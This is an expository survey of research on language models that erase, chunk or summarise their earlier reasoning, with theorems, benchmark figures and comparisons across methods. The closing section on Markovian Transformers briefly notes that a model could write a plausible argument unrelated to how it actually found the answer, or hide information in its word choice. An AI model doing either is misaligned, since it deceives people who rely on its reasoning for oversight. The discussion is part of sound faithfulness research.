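PENCIL, the erasing method of Yang and colleagues, shows that a model can forget most of its working and still run any algorithm. The model marks off a piece of working and then writes its result. The software deletes the working and keeps the earlier context and the result:

context + working + result → context + result

For example, the model can check whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula by trying a value for one variable, exploring what follows, then keeping only the verdict and erasing the rest. For formulas with ten variables, this cut the longest text the model had in view at once from 13,804 tokens to 2,507.

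The main theorem compares PENCIL with a Turing machine, a model of a computer with a tape of cells. For any Turing machine, there is a fixed, finite-size transformer with which PENCIL gives the same output as the machine. When the machine takes T steps and uses S cells, PENCIL writes at most a constant times T tokens and never has more than a constant times S tokens in view.

An ordinary chain of thought that simulates the machine needs a context that grows in proportion to T, because nothing is removed from it. T can be far larger than the number of cells the machine uses, since a computation can reuse the same cells many times. If the context may grow only polynomially with the input, PENCIL can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with polynomial memory. Under the same limit, an ordinary chain of thought can solve only problems in P, the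 class solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE.

The O(T) bound depends on when the model summarises. Suppose the state has 1,000 tokens and the machine takes a million steps. Rewriting the state after every step would take a billion tokens. In the construction, the model instead summarises only once the text is more than twice as long as the state, so it writes about 1,000 new tokens between summaries and about two million in total.

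An inductive scratchpad has the greater disadvantage when each state holds only one small operation. It could avoid this by performing many small operations in sequence within each state and ending the state with a fresh summary, but the training data would then have to teach the model when to summarise.

Yang and colleagues tested small transformers with a context window of 2,048 tokens. On formulas with ten variables, PENCIL was right 100% of the time and an ordinary chain of thought was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On the full version of Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners, PENCIL scored 97% and the ordinary chain of thought scored 25%. These gaps mostly show the benefit of fitting into the window, since the full working for the puzzle could run to about 151,000 tokens and the researchers cut off whatever did not fit.

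Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved an exact match between window size and memory. Their transformers have a fixed number of parameters, each stored with a fixed number of bits, and may write as many tokens as they like. For any non-decreasing function s(n) ≥ n, where n is the input length,

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

WINDOW[s(n)] is the set of yes/no problems that such a transformer can solve when each new token depends on only the last O(s(n)) tokens. SPACE[s(n)] is the set of yes/no problems that a Turing machine can solve with O(s(n)) cells.

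One direction is simple because a Turing machine can store the tokens in the window and calculate the next one. For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue that contains the tape. At each step, the transformer reads the oldest token and writes an updated version at the end, and the old one drops out of the window. The whole tape passes through the queue repeatedly. Simulating a machine that takes t(n) steps requires O(t(n)·s(n)) tokens, because one machine step may require a full pass through the tape.

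Li and Wang later reduced the number of tokens per machine step from the order of s(n) to the order of s(n)^(6k/K) in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025). Here k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. With two tapes, eight layers and six heads per layer, the exponent is 1/4. For a memory of 10,000 cells, that means 10 tokens per step instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The method spreads the tape over queues of different sizes, so the model rarely has to move the large ones.

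The argument for the first direction carries over to an inductive scratchpad. If states have at most S tokens, the model attends to at most about n + 2S tokens at once, so a Turing machine with O(n + S) cells can compute anything the model can. Forgetting earlier steps therefore does not reduce computing power as long as the states are as large as the memory the algorithm needs. If they are smaller, extra steps cannot make up for the missing memory.

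Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that these theorems need a window that grows with the input, so they describe a family of transformers rather than one deployed model. They prove that if a model with a fixed window reads a long input in pieces, summarising as it goes, the whole system has only a constant amount of memory. It therefore can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal, or whether a binary sum of arbitrary length is correct. An inductive scratchpad doesn't summarise the question, but the whole question has to fit in the window.

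None of the theorems show that training would find the right weights, either.

### Setting work aside instead of erasing it

A model can also store unfinished work and return to it later. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) lets a model call itself on a smaller problem. The new call starts with a fresh context, while the software keeps the old context on a stack that the model can't see. When the call ends, the software restores the old context exactly and adds only the answer.

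For S(n) ≥ n, this method needs only O(S(n)) tokens in view at a time to solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in 2^O(S(n)) steps. Provably, no method that keeps everything in one context of that size, even with summarising, can solve problems beyond those a Turing machine can solve with O(S(n)) tape cells. The extra power comes from the stack, which can become exponentially large.

In a test on 4×4 Go, small transformers had to reproduce a solver's complete search. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model got 38.5% exactly right, PENCIL 5.6% and an ordinary chain of thought 1.0%. Erasing finished work improved generalisation only slightly in this test, while storing unfinished work on a stack outside the context improved it considerably. With such a stack, a model working on the branching graph would not have to copy the path at every step, but it would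 still need a record of the finished nodes.

### A fact that drops out

In the six-node search, suppose the model copies s[6] wrongly and drops A from the path. In the resulting state, the search is at B, D and E are finished, and there is no node to return to. The rule for that state is to stop and answer "no path", so the model never tries C and gets the answer wrong, even though every later step follows the rule.

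Losing D from the finished nodes may do less harm. The model might only search D again.

In a full scratchpad, the earlier steps would still show that the search reached B from A. A model could use them to notice the mistake, although nothing guarantees that it would. In an inductive scratchpad, the model can no longer see those steps. It could in theory start again from the question, which it still sees, but it would need a sign that something was wrong and a rule for restarting, and training on correct states alone provides neither.

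The loss is more serious if the missing fact was never in the question. In Abbe and colleagues' tasks, the question determines every state, so a model could recover any lost fact by starting again. A random choice, or a measurement that arrives partway through, is permanently lost once a state omits it.

### Someone has to know the steps

A model cannot efficiently discover useful steps for a high-globality task from the final answer alone, so Abbe and colleagues conclude that the designer of an inductive scratchpad has to make an "educated guess" about which steps to use as training targets, based on some knowledge of the task.

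Abbe and colleagues write that learning a task may help a model develop useful internal representations for other tasks, even when the designer knows the task fully. In theory, a designer could have the scratchpad imitate a Turing machine, which would cover any problem solvable in polynomial time. But Abbe and colleagues think a more generic scratchpad, such as one based on induction, would be more useful in practice.

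An inductive scratchpad is harder to design than a full one because the steps must be correct and each state, together with the question, must also contain enough information to determine the next state. If the graph search records only the current node, the training data contain the same question and the same state B with three different targets, and the model can at best guess among them. A designer can at least check for this by searching the data for identical pairs of question and state with different next states.

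PENCIL has the same dependence, since Yang and colleagues wrote programs that solve each type of problem and recorded the programs' steps as training data. Prompting a large language model doesn't remove it either. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), each call to a model made one move in the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The previous move is useful because the standard strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk and moving one of the others. People had worked out the strategy and what information to pass to each call before the first call was made.

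Abbe and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of scratchpads to future work. They suggest that a model pretrained on many inductive tasks might learn to write the special tokens by itself on a new task. The model would still have to determine which information to include in the state.

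## Do large language models gain from the same restriction?

Nobody seems to have published a test of Abbe and colleagues' suggestion that a model pretrained on many inductive tasks might start to write START and # on a new one. Researchers have instead used software to delete a large language model's old reasoning and let the model continue from what is left. The models often reason as well as they did before, or better. But most of them keep far more text than an inductive scratchpad does, and forgetting is only one possible reason for the gains.

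### Reasoning in chunks

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Normally, the whole chain stays visible. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced a method called Delethink that cuts the chain into chunks. The model first reasons as usual for up to 8,000 tokens. The software then clears the context and builds a new prompt from three pieces of text:

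- the question
- the first 100 or so tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan
- the last 4,000 tokens of the previous chunk

The model continues from this prompt for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the process repeats. With one full chunk and four continuations, it can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens while its context never holds much more than 8,000.

The software also recomputes the keys and values of the carried text, so they can't retain information from deleted text as they did in *MEMENTO*. Positions restart with each chunk. Delethink therefore both hides the history and resets positions, as the inductive scratchpad does.

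No training example shows the model what to write near the end of a chunk. The model gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and every chunk of a solution shares the credit. A model that restates its useful results before a chunk ends should earn more reward, so training should encourage this.

Aghajohari and colleagues used Delethink to train R1-Distill 1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained a second copy in the ordinary way, with its full history visible and the same limit of 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored higher on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The last two are the fairer tests, because the researchers used AIME 2024 to choose the best version of each model. A model trained with only 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5% worse than the Delethink model, so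 the later chunks were useful.

On PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), Delethink only matched or slightly beat ordinary training.

The largest difference appeared when the models could write more tokens than in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000. Some AIME 2025 problems took it up to 140,000 tokens to solve. The researchers then trained it for another 150 steps on harder problems, with a limit of 96,000 tokens. It reached 49% on AIME 2024, and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

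Much of this benefit may come from how the model is run rather than what it learned. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran the ordinarily trained model in 8,000-token chunks, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had gained from all of its reinforcement learning. They suggest that the model kept working because it no longer had any sign that it was near its usual limit. The gain was smaller with 16,000-token chunks. Hiding the step count may have helped similarly on the cycle task.

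The original R1-Distill models also did well when reasoning in chunks before any such training. The table compares these results with results from the same models reasoning normally, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Model size | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, chunks | AIME 2025, ordinary | AIME 2025, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 37.2% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 64.1% | 40.5% | 47.1% |
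| 14 billion | 68.9% | 71.8% | 52.8% | 52.5% |

The benefit nearly disappears in the largest model. On GPQA Diamond, the two methods were within two points of each other at every size.

These results make it hard to say how much reinforcement learning taught the models to leave a usable state. The models could already continue from a fragment of their own reasoning, which Aghajohari and colleagues consider one reason the training worked. A version with 2,000-token chunks provides some evidence of adaptation. It started much lower than the versions with larger chunks and improved steadily, but never caught up with them.

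### Seven months of computing instead of 27

Delethink is mainly meant to reduce the computation that long reasoning requires. When the full history is visible, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the attention computation. With fixed-size chunks, the computation only doubles.

Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens would take 27 H100-months with the ordinary method and 7 with Delethink. An H100-month is one month of work by an H100, a processor widely used for AI. They based these estimates on the time taken by single training steps, because training the ordinary version in full was too expensive for them.

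The saving is much smaller for shorter reasoning. At 24,000 tokens, a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 seconds without it. Below about 30,000 tokens, Delethink needs slightly more arithmetic, because the model processes most tokens twice, once when it writes them and again when they start the next chunk. It was still faster because it used less memory, which let the hardware work on more solutions at once.

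Delethink differs from the inductive scratchpad in more than its purpose:

| | Inductive scratchpad | Delethink |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is cut | At a separator the model writes | After a fixed number of tokens |
| What carries over | One state, about 7 to 46 tokens in the arithmetic tasks | The last 4,000 tokens |
| How the model learns what to carry | From correct states | From a reward for the final answer |
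| Main aim | Solving longer problems | Making long reasoning cheaper |

A 4,000-token passage can hold hundreds of small steps, so Delethink doesn't require each step to follow from the previous one alone. The passage also isn't guaranteed to contain everything the model needs to continue. The cut can fall in the middle of a calculation, and a result from 5,000 tokens earlier is lost unless the model has repeated it.

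### How far back does a chain of thought reach?

Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether carrying less text makes models less accurate, as it should if they often need results from much earlier in their reasoning. They varied the carried text from 1,000 to 7,000 tokens while keeping chunks at 8,000 tokens and the total budget fixed. The accuracy of the untrained R1-Distill models barely changed. On these tasks, keeping the question, the opening of the reasoning and the last 1,000 tokens worked about as well as keeping the last 7,000.

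This doesn't prove that the earlier steps were irrelevant, because a model that has lost a result may work it out again, which the final accuracy would not show.

Other models depended more on older text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model, did clearly better on AIME and LiveCodeBench when it could carry more of it forward. Its developers had trained it with a context of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the R1-Distill models. With 4,000-token chunks, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model also did better on most tasks when it carried more. With 2,000-token chunks, the untrained models almost never finished within the budget.

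Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of their ordinary accuracy when reasoning in 16,000-token chunks but lost some with 8,000-token chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues also took the majority answer from repeated attempts at each GPQA Diamond question. By this measure, GPT-OSS solved 161 questions in chunks and 159 normally, while Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

The researchers also tested crosswords, which they expected to cause trouble because the model has to remember the words it has already found, whose letters constrain the others. Both large models did about as well in chunks as they did normally on 7×7 puzzles, but worse on 14×14 puzzles. As in a graph search, old entries stay relevant and the state keeps growing. Neither model had been trained under the restriction, so training might reduce the drop in performance, but it could not make a grid fit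 into a passage too short to hold it.

These experiments are indirect evidence about whether models depend on distant steps. A more direct test would change or remove one early result and measure how often the answer changed.

### Passing on a summary

The last few thousand tokens of a chain of thought are an arbitrary choice of state. A summary can include an important result from any point in the reasoning, but only if the model recognises it as important.

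*InftyThink* (2025) teaches models to alternate between reasoning and summarizing, carrying forward only the latest summary. To make the training data, the researchers cut existing long solutions into fragments and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct summarize each one. The model therefore learns from supplied states, as in an inductive scratchpad, although nobody checks that each summary is sufficient. *InftyThink+* (2026) keeps the same format and adds reinforcement learning. The model ends the process by writing a conclusion instead of another summary.

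In *Markov Chain of Thought for Efficient Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), the model carries forward a simplified question instead. After each step of a derivation, it rewrites the problem to include what it has worked out, so a problem about three boxes of 12 pencils might become one about 36 pencils. The next step depends only on the new version. As in the shift method for addition, the model no longer sees even the original question, so a condition left out of the rewritten problem is lost. In *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model pass on vectors instead of text.

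*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about summaries. In each turn, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, then combines that reasoning with its previous summary into a new summary of at most about 2,000 tokens. The software deletes the reasoning, and the next turn starts from the question and the new summary.

This improved accuracy without any training. On HMMT 2025, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from about 40% with one turn to 57% with twelve. Summaries of two or more paragraphs worked best, better than passing on the whole last response, while summaries that gave only the answer worked badly.

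Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason from its summaries. The table compares methods based on the same model and also includes Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialised reasoning model of the same size that keeps its full history. FrontierScience is a set of science problems, whereas the training problems were all mathematics.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
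|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one turn | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Original model with summaries | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then summaries | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained to refine its whole last response | 60.4% | 61.3% | 52.2% | 33.5% |
| Trained with summaries | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, full history | 81.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |

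The model trained with summaries did best on every test except AIME 2025, where the specialised model had a clear lead. Wu and colleagues consider the other three tests more reliable because they appeared after the training data and the original model.

The summary method and the method that refines the whole last response both hide older turns, so comparing them shows the benefit of a shorter and better-organised state. That benefit was substantial in mathematics but almost zero in science.

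On HMMT 2025, the trained model kept improving up to 512,000 tokens, or 32 turns, and reached nearly 70%. During training, it worked in pieces of 16,000 tokens and went through only three turns at a time. But from the second round of training onwards, it could start from summaries saved earlier, so it also practised on states from later turns. On AIME 2025 at 192,000 tokens, the second stage of training added 9.4 points with saved summaries and about 4 points without them.

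More turns also don't mean a longer problem here. The original model nearly always reached an answer within its first 16,000 tokens. In later turns, it mostly checked the answer in the summary, and sometimes tried another approach or repeated the same one. A parity model that writes 51 states needs all of them to reach the answer, whereas this model makes up to 32 attempts at one problem and writes a summary between them.

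The notes seem to help more than extra attempts alone. On IMO-AnswerBench, one sequence of 16 turns beat a majority vote among 16 independent attempts of the same length. The method also solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With 16 tries of 256,000 tokens each, the original model solved 20% of these problems using summaries, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

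Wu and colleagues also tried Delethink on Qwen3-4B-Instruct without further training. Its accuracy rose with more tokens but levelled off near that of ordinary reasoning, well below the summary method. One reason was that the model stopped once it had given an answer, whereas a summary prompted it to check that answer. They did not train the model with Delethink, so the experiment does not compare the two methods at their best.

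Wu and colleagues tried to teach a model to write better summaries by rewarding each one according to how often the next turn succeeded, but the resulting model was no better than the original. A good summary of a very hard problem may still be followed by failure and earn no reward, a weakness related to one in Abbe and colleagues' agnostic scratchpad. The successful version therefore trained only the reasoning that followed a summary.

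The researchers expect little benefit on problems that require a long search, because a short summary can't list everything the model has already tried. They did not test this, but the crossword results are consistent with it.

*QED-Nano* (2026) applied the method to writing proofs. Reward rose faster and more steadily during training than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but in the final evaluation the two trained models performed about equally well when each had only one turn.

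### One move per call

Language models can also work under a restriction almost as strict as the inductive scratchpad's, in which each call produces one step. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly this way. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not write long reasoning, without extra training. When models have to write the whole solution in one response, their success rate collapses beyond five or six disks.

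The short calls made it practical to correct errors by voting. For each move, the system asked the model repeatedly and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls agree with one another, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. With k = 2, the chance of a perfect solution is about 35%, and with k = 3, it is about 99.9%.

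Voting is much less efficient when each call makes many moves, because a vote is useful only if the whole sequence is right. By the researchers' formula, at the same error rate, the task would be nearly three times as expensive with 1,000 moves per call and about 22,000 times as expensive with 10,000. So short, separate steps can help even if the model ignores irrelevant history perfectly.

The error rate per move stayed stable as the researchers added disks, as expected of a memoryless process whose state contains everything the next step needs. The calculation for voting assumes independent errors, but the errors were only approximately independent. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted because their errors tended to be correlated, and one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

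*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compares this approach with ways of keeping more history. Emmanuel Abbé also led the work on the inductive scratchpad. Pushkin and Abbé gave several reasoning models the best strategy for each puzzle and tested three arrangements, in which the model wrote the whole solution in one response, wrote as many moves as it chose before restarting from the current state, or made one move per call.

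One move per call generally worked best. This supports the restriction, but the arrangements differ in more than how much history the model sees. With one move per call, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 2,200 tokens per move on a 143-move puzzle, probably far more than it would have written per move in a single response.

On the harder problems, however, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make several moves before restarting. Pushkin and Abbé traced this to a few difficult states in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row of cells. Most moves in this puzzle were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time, whereas errors in the Tower of Hanoi were fairly evenly spread.

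Often the hard part was copying the board. o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long block of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a block of blue ones. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share, and with one move per call, no later step can undo it.

Some extra context helped with the hard moves. On the hardest move of one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from the state just before that move. When it started earlier and continued through the hard move, it was right 74% of the time from one move back and 100% from two moves back. The current board was a sufficient state in every case, so the extra moves gave the model no new information about the puzzle. They must have helped it in some other way to apply a rule it could not apply reliably in isolation.

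LEAD uses this effect. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current state and the previous one, and the system takes a vote among the predictions for the disputed move. The table gives o4-mini's success rates.

| Pieces of each colour | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

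With 13 pieces of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 0.46 million for single calls.

### Errors that stay in view

A wrong result can cause further errors because later steps use it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models also became more likely to make new mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. They gave the models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The length of the context did not fully explain the effect. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer were less affected.

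The usual formula for the chance of getting all k steps right, p^k, assumes the same chance of error at every step. If visible mistakes lead to more mistakes, p falls after the first one and long solutions deteriorate faster. Deleting the history would remove the influence of earlier mistakes, although a wrong value in the current state would remain. The benefit should be greatest when a solution can tolerate a few errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong move spoils a perfect solution, so it matters little whether others follow.

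Correct steps can have the opposite effect. In the GPT-5.2 example, the model got the hard move right whenever it got the move before it right. Pushkin and Abbé found a weaker version of this pattern in o4-mini. Hiding the history therefore removes useful examples as well as harmful ones, and whether this helps overall probably depends on how often the model is right.

Experiments with budget forcing suggest that even correct old reasoning can be harmful. Budget forcing deletes the end of the model's response, adds a cue such as "Wait", and makes the model continue with all the earlier text still visible. Aghajohari and colleagues found that this lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 24.6%, while reasoning in chunks raised it to 37.2%. On one geometry problem, the model found the right answer, confirmed it through two forced continuations,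 then reconsidered parts it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

Budget forcing doesn't always lower scores, though. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HMMT 2025 from 39.8% to 46.7%, compared with 56.7% with summaries. The cue to continue after a finished answer is itself unnatural, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much harm the visible history does.

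### Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

An ordinary model can still attend to the question when it writes its answer, so it may work out the answer directly and make little use of the reasoning in between. If so, the reasoning would be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, and hiding parts of it would not reliably test what the model needs.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a question, writes a chain of thought of limited length, and then has to produce the answer from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning from which the model can predict the correct answer. Hiding the question makes this stricter than most inductive scratchpads, but the model hands over its reasoning only once instead of repeating the step.

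Training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 36.1% to 79.9% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). On average, the models scored within about 3 to 4 points of models trained the same way but with the question still visible. So for these short problems, a written state can hold nearly everything the model needs to answer.

To test whether the models used their written reasoning, Viteri and colleagues corrupted it in several ways. The corruption reduced the probability of the correct answer more in the restricted models than in similar models that could also see the question. This suggests that ordinary models get part of their answer directly from the question, so their written steps don't show everything they rely on.

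Some of the difference follows from the design, because the restricted model has no other source of information when its reasoning is damaged. The model's dependence on the text also doesn't make the text an accurate account of how it found the answer. It could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a plausible argument that contains it. It could also hide information in its choice of words, although Viteri and colleagues argue that a penalty for writing differently from the original model discourages this in practice.
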